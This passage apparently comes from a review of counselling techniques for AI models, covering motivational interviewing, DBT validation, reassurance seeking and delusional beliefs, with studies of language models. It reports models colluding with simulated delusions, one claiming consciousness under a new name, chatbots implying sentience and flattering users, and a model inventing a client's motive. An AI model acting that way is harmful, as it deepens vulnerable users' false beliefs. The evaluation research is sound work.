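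Sustain talk could simply reveal who is least ready to change. A New Zealand trial by Sellman and colleagues avoids this problem by testing the effect of steering people toward change. It compared motivational interviewing with equally client-centred counselling that did not steer people in any direction. Six months later, fewer of the people who had received motivational interviewing were drinking heavily, while the undirected counselling had done no better than ordinary treatment.

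The evidence for the role of empathy is also weak. The idea for motivational interviewing came partly from an earlier study in which the empathy of nine counsellors accounted for two-thirds of the variation in their clients' drinking six months later. The meta-analysis found almost no such relationship. That may be because counsellors in trials are trained and closely supervised, and nearly all of them scored well on empathy, which leaves little variation to study. A cold or dismissive assistant might still do harm that these studies couldn't detect.

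The best-supported advice for an assistant is to avoid provoking a user into arguing for the status quo. According to Magill and colleagues, people still need to be able to talk about both sides, so this doesn't mean avoiding the subject.

### Scoring a conversation

Counsellors' opinions of their own skill in motivational interviewing have turned out to be unrelated to how well they do it, so researchers score recordings instead. The usual instrument is the one that Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014) set out in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, known as the MITI. A trained rater gives the session several marks from 1 to 5 and counts particular behaviours, such as questions, reflections and confrontations. Jha and colleagues list the thresholds:

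| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score: encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score: partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections for each question | 1 | 2 |

The manual describes each score in words. *MIThinker* (2026), a paper on a language model for counselling, reproduces two of the scales. On the scale for encouraging change talk, a counsellor gets 1 for paying it no particular attention, 3 for often attending to it but missing some opportunities, and 5 for making a marked and consistent effort to deepen it.

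Motivational interviewing comes closer to having a measurable standard than any other technique covered so far. Padesky's scale also scores recorded sessions, but the MITI has pass marks, and its scores depend less on the rater's judgment. In Jha and colleagues' study, a psychiatrist and a psychologist learned to use the MITI from the manual, 20 example transcripts and three rounds of practice. Their agreement was good to excellent except on rare behaviours.

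However, a conversation can meet the thresholds without helping anyone. Magill and colleagues found that the ratio of reflections to questions had no clear relationship with the share of change talk (r = 0.03), and the share of complex reflections had only a tiny one (r = 0.05). If a developer trained a model to meet the thresholds, half of them would reward habits that have little known effect on clients.

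### Language models as motivational interviewers

Language models can score highly on measures of motivational interviewing. Jha and colleagues had ten models rewrite the counsellor's side of counselling transcripts, one reply at a time, and eight reached at least "fair" on all four measures. The researchers then tested the best three on 34 real sessions conducted by an addiction psychiatrist. At least 96% of each model's reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, which was just short of "fair". The models also made at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions.

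Jha and colleagues suspect that the scoring produced some of this gap. The psychiatrist's typical turn was seven words long, and the models' were between 27 and 46. "Yeah" can be the most helpful thing to say, but it earns no credit, whereas a complex reflection always does. In one session, a man said that he hadn't smoked or drunk until he graduated because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said, "Okay." One of the models replied that he had made a "very conscious choice" to go in a different direction from his father, who drank heavily. That reply counts as a skilled reflection, but it endorses a motive that the model made up.

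The models' replies also had no effect on the rest of the conversation, because the client's words were fixed and each new turn followed the psychiatrist's earlier replies. Scores were lower when a model had to hold the whole conversation. In a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues, GPT-4o talked to actors playing patients for 45 minutes and averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". It had a simpler prompt than Jha and colleagues' models, which may explain part of the difference.

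The most informative test with real people is by Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. They built a chatbot on GPT-4o with clinicians, who noticed that it talked too much and brought up smoking too soon. They then prompted it to be brief, build rapport and leave planning until the client's sustain talk had died down. After this revision, 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence they could quit, each had one conversation with it, typically lasting about 19 minutes.

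A week later, their average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. They also rated quitting as slightly more important, but their readiness to quit hardly changed (5.2 to 5.5, a difference small enough to be chance). About 60% became more confident and roughly 14% became less confident. In another study, five sessions with human counsellors over ten weeks raised confidence by 2.5 points.

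The study had no control group. People chosen for low confidence tend to score higher the next time whatever happens in between, and the participants were paid and may have wanted to please the researchers. Confidence does predict quitting, but a rise in confidence doesn't show that anyone quit.

The chatbot followed motivational interviewing closely, but that evidently didn't give the smokers everything they wanted from a counsellor. An automated rater, also running on GPT-4o, judged 98% of its utterances consistent with the technique, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. The smokers gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy, compared with an average of 46 for nurses in another study, and marked it down on taking an interest in them as a whole person and on helping them make a plan.

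Recognising ambivalence may be harder for a model than responding to it. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) cites evidence that language models have trouble identifying the motivation of people who have no established health goal. The chatbot in the study, which gave diet advice to ambivalent people, used motivational interviewing techniques about as much as human counsellors did. But the humans relied heavily on reflections and moved towards open questions as the conversation went on, while the chatbot mixed reflections with affirmations and occasional summaries.

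All these tests used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still have to tell them which change to encourage.

### When to steer and when to stay neutral

In the second conversation about the wedding, the assistant treated going as the change to encourage, although the user hadn't asked it to. If it had instead decided that the user needed to break away from an unkind sister, it would have used the same skills to reflect "I'm not going to stand there while she ignores me" and wouldn't have mentioned the shoes. The choice of which change to encourage therefore also determines which of the user's reasons get most of the attention.

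*Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012) defines equipoise as a counsellor's conscious decision to stay neutral about what the client does. It differs from equanimity, a general quality that a counsellor should have whether or not they are steering the client towards a choice. Counsellors would normally stay neutral with someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child or donate a kidney, but not with someone who drives drunk. They disagree about whether to stay neutral on the many decisions that fall between these.

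The wedding decision is more like the kidney decision. It depends on the user's own values, so an assistant should stay neutral by default. It could reflect both sides with equal weight: "You've been looking forward to this for a long time, and you can't face being ignored in front of everyone." Then it could ask as much about staying away as about going. If the user writes, "I want to go, but I can't make myself book the train," they have chosen the goal themselves, and the assistant can reasonably help them towards it.

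In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick deny that motivational interviewing is a way of tricking people into doing what you want. Their denial is easier to accept when the client has named the goal, though that still leaves open whether the client has consented to being steered toward it.

Neutral questions can still influence a decision. Carey and colleagues randomly assigned 509 heavy drinkers to motivational interviewing with or without an exercise in listing the pros and cons. People drank less than the comparison groups only when the interviewing left out the exercise, apparently because the list reminded people of what they liked about drinking. In four experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer, weighing both sides of a goal made undecided people less committed to it and people who had already decided more committed. A user who has already decided to miss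 the wedding might therefore come out of a balanced discussion even more determined to miss it. An assistant should find out whether the user is still deciding before it offers to go through the pros and cons.

### What the method can't settle

In *MI and Psychotherapy*, Miller explains that he designed motivational interviewing specifically for ambivalence about change, not as a complete therapy. It has no procedure for finding out whether a belief is true, so the user could decide to go to the wedding and still be wrong about why their sister hasn't replied.

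Motivational interviewing can strengthen a mistaken belief when it is used on a question of fact. The counsellor picks out the client's reasons on one side and repeats them in a summary, much as the agent in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle picked examples that fitted a guess. This does little harm to a smoker who wants to quit, because the purpose is to help them act on a decision. But suppose someone writes, "I think my blood pressure tablets are giving me headaches, and I want to stop taking them." If the assistant treats stopping as the change, the person's suspicion about the tablets becomes change talk, and skilful reflection could strengthen it without anyone checking whether it is true. The assistant should first deal with the facts, including that stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be dangerous.

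A necessary correction can also violate the technique's standards. The Center for Care Innovations defines confronting to include warning, disagreeing and arguing, and considers all three inconsistent with the method. The MITI is more flexible, with a separate code for persuading someone with their permission. But asking permission first would delay an urgent warning, such as the one about paracetamol.

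## What does validation achieve, alone and before a challenge?

An assistant has to give an urgent warning immediately, but it usually has time to acknowledge the user's feelings before challenging a belief. Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) has an unusually detailed account of how to do this. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed DBT for people who were repeatedly suicidal, and it is now a leading treatment for borderline personality disorder, in which people have great difficulty managing their emotions.

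### Six levels of validation

In *Levels of Validation*, a short training video, Linehan goes through six ways to validate someone. The replies below are examples for the user whose sister hasn't answered.

| Level | What the listener does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | What had you texted her about? |
| 2 | Reflects back without judging | She hasn't answered for three days, you've taken that to mean she wants you out of her life, and it hurts. |
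| 3 | Suggests what the person may be feeling but hasn't said | I wonder if part of you was looking forward to the wedding. Is that right? |
| 4 | Shows how the reaction follows from its causes | If she has stopped speaking to you before, I can see why this silence worries you. |
| 5 | Acknowledges what is valid or normal in the reaction | Three days without a word from your sister would hurt most people. |
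| 6 | Treats the person as an equal | I don't know why she hasn't answered. You know her far better than I do, so what else could it be? |

Accounts of the last two levels differ. Linehan's sixth level includes pointing out that everyone makes mistakes, but Palo Alto University places normalising at level five. It describes level six as responding to the client as you would to anyone else, without condescending to them or treating them as fragile.

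Some kinds of validation are harder for an assistant than for a therapist. Suggesting a feeling the person hasn't mentioned is risky with only a few lines of text to go on, and Palo Alto University advises therapists to phrase such suggestions as questions and be willing to be wrong. Explaining a reaction by the person's past requires knowing that past. People also show that they are someone's equal by saying they've been through the same thing, which an assistant can't honestly say.

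### Finding the part that is valid

DBT therapists assume that some part of every reaction is valid, however unreasonable the reaction looks from outside. They look for that part and validate it, not the whole reaction. Swales and Heard explain that the therapist identifies and confirms the parts of a client's feelings, thoughts, actions and goals that fit the facts.

In the message about the sister, the user's hurt makes sense after three days of silence, and wanting to avoid more hurt is reasonable. But the assistant has no grounds to confirm that the sister has cut the user off. If she had written to say so, the assistant could confirm that belief, though doing so would be endorsement rather than validation.

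The choice of level matters when someone has behaved badly. Suppose the user had sent the sister 20 abusive texts overnight. "Anyone would have done that" would be false, and it would excuse the texts. "I can see how three days of silence got you to that point" explains the texts without approving of them. Palo Alto University makes the same distinction, saying that behaviour can be understandable without being acceptable or effective.

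DBT also teaches clients a skill called "Check the facts", which *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes as the counterpart of validation. It is for people who treat an emotion as proof of what caused it, as in "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong." The user makes a similar mistake if they reason that it wouldn't hurt this much unless their sister had meant it to. An assistant that only validated the hurt would not address that reasoning.

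### Why the therapy also presses for change

DBT grew out of failed attempts in the 1970s to treat suicidal people with methods aimed only at changing their behaviour. According to *First do no harm*, clients found the emphasis on change invalidating. Many withdrew from therapy, and some attempted to end their lives. But Linehan didn't think compassion was enough either. She had been a psychiatric inpatient and came to believe that the staff's efforts to help had reinforced her suicidal behaviour.

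Linehan and colleagues later compared DBT with a treatment based on acceptance in *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (2002). According to Psychiatric Times, 23 people with borderline personality disorder and heroin dependence received a year of either DBT or a combination of meetings such as Narcotics Anonymous and validating therapy with no direct emphasis on change. Everyone also took a replacement drug for heroin. Drug use fell in both groups, but in the last four months it rose again in the validating therapy group, while the DBT group kept its gains.

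The trial suggests that validation can support people for a long time and still not be enough. But the trial was very small, and DBT differs from validating therapy in many ways besides pressing for change. The comparison treatment also included Narcotics Anonymous, which asks its members to change, so it wasn't pure acceptance.

Patients' accounts also support combining validation with challenge. *Transdiagnostic patient experiences of dialectical behavioural therapy*, a review of interview studies, found that patients valued validation highly, but that relationships offering both safety and challenge were pivotal in helping them change. One patient praised a therapist who "doesn't sugar-coat anything" and helped them understand why they sometimes didn't want to come.

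### Experiments on being understood or dismissed

Researchers have tested validation in the laboratory by upsetting people and then responding to them in different ways. In an experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students worked on stressful arithmetic. Those who received invalidating comments, which told them in effect that their reactions were wrong, felt worse and worse, and their heart rates rose. The heart rates of those who received validating comments fell, but their mood didn't change significantly. The experiment had no third group for comparison, so it couldn't show whether validation had helped or invalidation had done harm.

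Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a control group in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, some volunteers told the experimenter how they felt and were told that many others had felt the same. Others were told that they shouldn't be so stressed, or that nobody else had reacted that way. The control group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply.

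The invalidated group felt less safe than the other two groups, and their heart rates rose relative to theirs. Eight of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again came from this group. The validated volunteers did no better than those who filled in the form. The researchers conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation.

That conclusion may be too strong for people in real distress. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of psychological disorder, and failing at arithmetic is a minor upset, so there was little to soothe. The form was also a demanding comparison, because people who used it rated their responses as understood and accepted at 4.18 out of 5 on average, against 4.75 for the validated group. Putting feelings into words without anyone objecting therefore seems to provide much of the experience of validation. An assistant may do little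 harm if it asks the user about the silence without commenting on the hurt, but it could do a lot by saying "You shouldn't be this upset over a text."

*The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a computer responded to students' emotions. The 126 students imagined a painful rejection, such as their mother's disappointment over exam marks, and then rated their emotions. The computer showed them that either 90% or only 10% of other people had reported the same strongest emotion. Each student did this twice and saw both messages.

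The validating message hardly changed how students felt overall. Their mood improved from 4.34 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 9 after the message meant to invalidate them. That message told them their reaction was rare, which is much milder than telling them they were wrong, and the researchers suspect that it surprised or interested people. But the experiment suggests that a stock line from an assistant, such as "Many people feel this way," is unlikely to help much.

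The effect also depended on the emotion. Among students who generally had trouble managing their emotions, the validating message improved mood more if they mainly felt shame or sadness, and less if they mainly felt fear. Kuo and colleagues suggest that hearing that others are afraid too may seem to confirm the danger. They propose validating shame and sadness before trying cognitive restructuring, and moving more directly to challenge or exposure when the problem is fear, but they didn't test either sequence.

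*The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect* followed 52 therapy clients from their third session to their seventh. When clients felt more validated than usual, they tended to leave with less negative emotion. But a session that is going well for other reasons may also feel more validating.

### When reassurance keeps a worry going

Validation and reassurance are easy to confuse because both comfort people. But reassuring a worried person means telling them that what they fear isn't so, which goes beyond calling the worry understandable. Honest reassurance is often what someone needs, but repeated reassurance can be harmful in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive doubts drive people to repeat certain actions, and in health anxiety, a persistent fear of being ill.

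Cognitive behavioural therapists describe reassurance seeking as a cycle. Suppose a doctor examines a man's mole and finds it harmless, but the man still asks his wife whether it looks like cancer. She says no, and his anxiety drops at once. That relief makes him more likely to ask the next time he feels anxious. But her answer can't make him certain, because the doctor might have missed something or the mole might have changed since. The doubt returns, he asks again, and he never learns that the anxiety would have faded without an answer. Treatment therefore helps people resist asking, and often teaches their families to stop answering.

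Challenging the fear can keep the same cycle going. If the man asks for the tenth time and an assistant takes him through the evidence against cancer again, it is still reassuring him, even if it uses careful Socratic questions.

Reassurance can also feel dismissive. Greville-Harris and colleagues cite research in which doctors told patients they had no underlying disease, and the patients felt nobody had taken their problem seriously. When doctors call symptoms normal without engaging with the worry, some patients describe more symptoms to make the doctor listen.

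An assistant could easily become part of such a cycle. It will answer the same question at any hour and as often as the user asks, whereas a husband or wife would get tired of it. If it has no memory of earlier conversations, it can't recognize a question the user asked in one of them. In Noshin and colleagues' study, a chatbot's statistics made a user with health anxiety more anxious. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the pattern therapists describe.

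Frequent questions don't prove that someone has OCD, and the assistant should still answer questions about new symptoms. It should answer a question properly the first time, then notice if the user repeats it without new facts. If the user asks for the sixth time that evening whether their sister hates them, it could write, "Nothing has changed since you last asked, so I can't tell you anything new. Not knowing is hard, and I don't think another guess from me will make it easier." This reply validates the user's discomfort without guessing again. The assistant could then ask what the user would like to do with the rest of the evening.

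### Four replies to the same thought

*Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of validation before a challenge. The researchers asked 389 Chinese-reading adults to imagine one of four everyday setbacks, each with a negative automatic thought. In one, which is very close to the sister message, someone takes longer than expected to answer a message, and the thought is that they may not care or may be rejecting you. The other setbacks were a failed presentation or poor result, a request for heavy revisions, and hesitating while speaking in public.

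Participants rated how far they believed the thought and how bad they felt, both before and after reading one reply. The researchers drafted the replies with the Chinese model DeepSeek, then selected and edited them. The neutral reply made general remarks about stressful thoughts. The empathetic reply acknowledged the feeling and called it understandable, without strongly challenging the thought. The Socratic reply consisted of questions about evidence, probabilities and other explanations. The combined reply validated the feeling, then added similar questions. The ratings below use seven-point scales, except the last, which is a score from 0 to 3 for a more balanced thought that participants wrote themselves.

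| Reply | Fall in belief | Fall in negative mood | Reactance | Quality of balanced thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Empathetic | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Socratic | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.02 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

The combined reply weakened belief more than either of its parts did alone. It also improved mood more than the Socratic reply did, but its small advantage over the empathetic reply could be due to chance. The Socratic reply scored highest on reactance, which is how far a reply felt preachy, pressuring, disrespectful or too challenging. Adding validation to it brought the score below that of the neutral reply. The results for belief and mood didn't differ reliably across the four situations.

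In the combined group, average belief fell from about 4.8 to 3.8, close to the middle of the scale. On average, these readers became unsure of the thought but did not come to believe the opposite. Being unsure is about right for someone who has heard nothing from their sister for three days.

On average, belief fell twice as much after the empathetic reply as after the neutral one, even though the empathetic reply contained no strong challenge. This is some evidence that an assistant can comfort people without entrenching their beliefs. However, the researchers designed that reply to acknowledge the feeling and call it normal. An overly agreeable assistant might also agree with the thought, for example by writing, "It does sound as though they're rejecting you," and none of the four styles was meant to do that.

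In the combined reply, validation and challenge may each have reduced belief separately. After adjustment for starting beliefs and other differences between participants, the empathetic reply reduced belief by 0.31 points more than the neutral reply, and the Socratic reply by 0.49 more. The combined reply reduced it by 0.73 more, close to the 0.80 expected if the two effects simply added together. The belief scores can therefore be explained without the common assumption that validation makes a person readier to hear the challenge, though the reactance scores fit that assumption.

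The experiment can't show that validation has to come first, because no group read the challenge first. Liu and colleagues suggest testing the reverse order. Until someone does, the better-supported advice is to include both validation and challenge, and putting validation first is a sensible guess.

Other limits affect how far the results apply to real conversations. Participants, about 85% of whom were students, imagined the setback and read a single prepared reply. They did not have to answer the Socratic questions, so the exercise was far from the dialogue Padesky describes. They gave their second ratings straight after reading, and the effects may not have lasted. The scoring of balanced thoughts also favoured the Socratic and combined replies, because full marks required separating facts from inferences, which those replies had just prompted people to do. "My friend may just be busy"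 earned only 2 because it did not separate them.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose thoughts that went beyond the evidence, so a fall in belief counted as success. If the friend in the story had been ending the friendship, the combined reply might have been the most misleading of the four. The experiment shows how to weaken a doubtful belief, but an assistant first has to work out whether the belief is doubtful.

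### Do therapists' challenges do harm?

People prefer a validating therapist, at least when they judge from a written reply. Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026), in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, had 972 adults in Israel read either a validating or a more directive and challenging reply from a therapist to the same client. Those who read the validating reply felt more recognised and less resistant, and were more willing to continue. The researchers expected the style to matter more to some narcissistic people than to others, but found no sign of that. Willingness to continue is useful in therapy, where people often drop out before they benefit. It is a poor measure of an assistant's quality, because people are also more willing to return to one that wrongly takes their side.

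Evidence from actual patients is weaker than it first appears. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, reviewed ten studies that compared therapists' transcribed statements with patients' symptoms or the therapeutic alliance. They report that supportive and exploratory statements were associated with improvement, and controlling and challenging ones with worse results. But the finding about challenge rests on one study of six depressed patients, which grouped challenges with interpretations, therapists' disclosures about themselves and comments on the therapeutic relationship. The finding about control comes mainly from a comparison of two patients who had the same therapist. In a study of 40 patients, some directive behaviour was weakly associated with improvement.

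The results for the alliance were inconsistent, and one shows why such correlations can mislead. In a study of 24 patients, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was poor. They had probably noticed a problem and were trying to repair it, rather than causing it with their support. Similarly, therapists may challenge some patients more because those patients aren't improving, as may have happened in the 1993 study of confrontation and drinking.

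How well a challenge works may also depend on the person. Besser and Zeigler-Hill cite a meta-analysis in which clients prone to reactance did better with less directive therapy, while other clients did better with more directive therapy. An assistant usually doesn't know at first which kind of person a user is, so it makes sense to begin gently and become more direct if the user welcomes it.

### What should follow the validation

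A reply can open well and still not help. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* examines moments when the relationship between a client and a helper becomes strained. The client may complain openly, or may withdraw by going along with a suggestion they don't accept. Twenty-two clinicians and trainees each read seven short conversations with such a moment between a user and a chatbot. They described what they would do next, then rated replies from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. The replies averaged 2.99 out of 5, with no reliable overall difference between the models.

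Clinicians and models both used validation often. The clinicians followed it with an open question, an explanation or a joint decision, while the models tended to treat it as the whole repair or to move too quickly to a solution. The study's design explains part of this difference, because each model had to choose one strategy from a list of ten and write one reply, while the clinicians could describe several steps. But even within one reply, the models could have asked about the person's feelings instead of assuming them. One clinician complained that the replies just assumed the person was in a lot of pain, and another said that such attempts at validation "might be really off".

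The clinicians disagreed about how useful it is for a model to agree with a client. One thought agreement helped when it supported accountability, as it might when a client says they owe their sister an apology. Others thought it held clients back by leaving their thinking unchallenged or helping them avoid a problem. Several thought it depended on timing. These are professional opinions about written examples, and the study didn't measure effects on clients.

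One clinician suggested telling a client that it was fine to stop for the day, but they would come back to the subject another time. A therapist with an appointment next week can do that. An assistant may never hear from the user again, so if the user is about to tell their family they won't be at the wedding, the assistant should ask now what else the silence could mean.

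## How should an assistant answer a belief that may be a delusion?

Suppose the user whose sister hasn't answered writes again, late on the fourth night:

> She isn't answering because the neighbours are intercepting my texts. They tap on the wall every time I write to her. I haven't slept for three nights, but I've nearly worked out the pattern.

In the first message, the user drew an ordinary conclusion from too little evidence. This message may be a sign of illness, which makes mistakes in either direction more harmful. Agreeing could strengthen a belief that is frightening the user and keeping them awake, while bluntly contradicting it could end the conversation or persuade the user that the assistant is involved too.

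### Delusion and collusion

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This definition depends partly on how a person holds a belief, and one message rarely shows how they would respond to contrary evidence. *Delusion Is Not a Bug* argues that a delusion is more than a false belief because it gives a person's experience a stable meaning when they are uncertain. If that is right, refuting the idea about the neighbours would leave the user with the same tapping and no explanation for it.

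The definition also shows why the experiments on conspiracy theories are a poor guide for responding to delusions. Costello and colleagues' participants became less confident in their beliefs when an AI gave them good evidence, but a person with a delusion tends not to.

Collusion is the clinical term for going along with such a belief. *When AI Colludes*, by the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen (2026), defines it as a clinician accepting an unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's reports or what is known about the illness. It is an error even when the patient is sincere. An assistant can collude by endorsing the belief or by giving advice that makes sense only if the belief is true. If a user believes the neighbours are listening, for example, the assistant might suggest texting from another room.

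### How cognitive therapy for psychosis responds

Cognitive therapy for psychosis adapts cognitive restructuring for people with delusions and hallucinations. It is slower, and a therapist would be unlikely to begin with a thought record. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call the clinical principle non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real to the person, avoids reinforcing the delusion, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. OpenAI's written rules on ungrounded beliefs are similar.

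| What the therapist does | What an assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the distress | That sounds frightening, especially after three nights without sleep. |
| Explores how the person reached the belief | When did you first notice the tapping? What made you connect it with your texts? |
| Offers ordinary explanations | Pipes often tap at night, and lack of sleep can make unrelated things seem connected. Could either be part of this? |
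| Involves other people | Is there someone you trust who could come over tonight? |
| Involves professional care | Three nights without sleep is a good reason to speak to a doctor today, whatever the tapping turns out to be. |

An assistant shouldn't send all of this at once. The order depends on how dangerous the situation is, so if the user were planning to confront the neighbours with a knife, the assistant would address safety first.

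An assistant can avoid arguing with the user and still say what it thinks. If the user asks, "Do you believe me?", the assistant could answer, "I believe that you're hearing tapping and that it scares you. I don't think the tapping shows that your neighbours are reading your texts, but I'd like to understand why it seems that way." According to research cited by Aquilina and colleagues, psychiatrists in acute care also question delusions cautiously, because patients can become defensive and stop trusting them.

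If a user believes the neighbours are interfering with texts to their sister, phoning her would show whether the texts are arriving. But this kind of test, called a behavioural experiment, is less reliable with someone who is already convinced. If the sister says she got every message, the user may decide that the neighbours told her to say so. A therapist would therefore ask in advance what each result would mean, and might wait until the person has some doubt before suggesting a test.

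#### How well the therapy works

Researchers disagree about how much the therapy helps. Jauhar and colleagues pooled the trials in 2014 and found that it reduced symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. The effect was 0.57 when the people rating the symptoms knew who had received therapy. When they didn't know, it was only 0.08, which could be due to chance. The raters' expectations may therefore account for much of the apparent benefit.

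Defenders of the therapy reply that it aims to make delusions less distressing and disruptive, which a symptom score may not measure. England's guideline body, NICE, recommends it for people with psychosis. But therapists usually deliver it over months, often to people who also take medication, so even a large effect in those trials wouldn't show that one conversation with an assistant could weaken a delusion. The best reason for an assistant to borrow this approach is that it avoids both endorsing the delusion and arguing with the user about it.

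### How models respond to simulated users

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a long delusional conversation changes a model's behaviour. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the model had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee record evidence for the simulation.

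The researchers then tested five other models with none of this conversation, 50 turns of it, or all of it, presented as if the model being tested had written the chatbot's side. Each test ended with a new message from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safe behaviour, such as offering other explanations or suggesting outside help.

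| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change, and already risky with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

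The same conversation history made some models more dangerous and others more careful. GPT-4o and Gemini continued Lee's story, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated what he had said as evidence that he was unwell. Praise had little to do with the danger, since the riskier models didn't flatter Lee much. Some of the most harmful replies contained no praise and assumed the simulation was real.

Gemini often tried to prevent harm without questioning the delusion. It urged Lee to stay on his medication, telling him this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. That argument would fail if Lee decided that the medication hid the glitches. GPT-5.2 responded better when Lee wanted to write to his family about the simulation. It declined to write that letter and drafted a different one, in which he told them that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed support.

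The study collected only one reply from each model to most messages, Lee was not a real patient, and developers have since released newer models. The study is good evidence that models differ and that a test without any history can misjudge them, but it can't show whether a person like Lee would have accepted GPT-5.2's letter.

#### Recognising distress without acting on it

To separate the effect of a delusion from the effect of distress, Aquilina and colleagues simulated 30 people, each with and without a delusion, in 16-turn conversations where distress rose to the point of self-harm or intent to harm others. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models.

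Some models were also less likely to suggest help when the user was delusional. During the most dangerous part of a conversation, the open model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the users were also delusional. When asked to assess the user, it identified the distress about as often in both cases, yet it could still go along with the user's reasons for self-harm.

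Assistants that accepted the user's premises for many replies in a row tended to make fewer attempts to get help for delusional users, but slightly more for users who were only distressed. Those that gave emotional validation for many replies in a row tended to make fewer attempts in both groups. Emotional validation therefore doesn't explain why the delusional conversations were different, but an assistant that keeps offering comfort can still delay an intervention.

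The researchers tried several remedies on the open models. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't reduce its confirmation of delusions. Asking it to look for a delusion and then plan its response reduced it, but users in danger still got less help when they had a delusion than when they didn't. In another simulation, adjusting a model's replies according to a running score of the user's delusion-related language substantially reduced the growth of such language over the conversation.

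Both remedies depend on recognising a delusion. In Aquilina and colleagues' tests, OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages that expressed only distress, and an assistant with this fault would treat many unhappy people as delusional.

#### Reacting too soon

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) show both kinds of mistake in one experiment. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, from a stressed and isolated man whose mild odd experiences gradually became psychotic ideas. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated his account as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and it told him to stop or limit his use of the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

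The researchers call Haiku's response premature medicalisation. GPT-5.1 Instant made a different mistake by never suggesting that the man step away from the chatbot, though it had settled into a clinical view of him by day 21 and offered plenty of support. Claude Opus 4.5 combined emotional support with advice to take a break. Because the man's messages were fixed in advance, the study can't show whether Haiku's early warnings would have helped him or driven him to a more agreeable chatbot.

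Informal tests in 2025 showed that firmness isn't enough. One model played people who became steadily more psychotic over 12 messages, then graded other models' replies. Kimi K2 rejected their claims most strongly, but in a confrontational style that therapists try to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in these tests but badly on a separate benchmark, possibly because the simulated users were visibly distressed in the tests and mostly curious and excited in the benchmark. A user who is excited about a discovery may therefore get less protection than one who is frightened.

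Researchers also differ on whether an assistant should name the problem. Sterna and colleagues treat a stable clinical interpretation as the highest stage of recognition. By contrast, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) has graders check whether a reply labels the user or their beliefs as psychotic, paranoid or delusional. They also check whether the reply validates the delusion, but acknowledging the user's emotions doesn't count as validation. An assistant can usually give the necessary warning without a label: "You haven't slept for three nights and you're frightened in your own home. I think you need help with this today."

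### What happened in real conversations

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. About half of the people discussed AI sentience, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and often told users that their ideas had grand significance.

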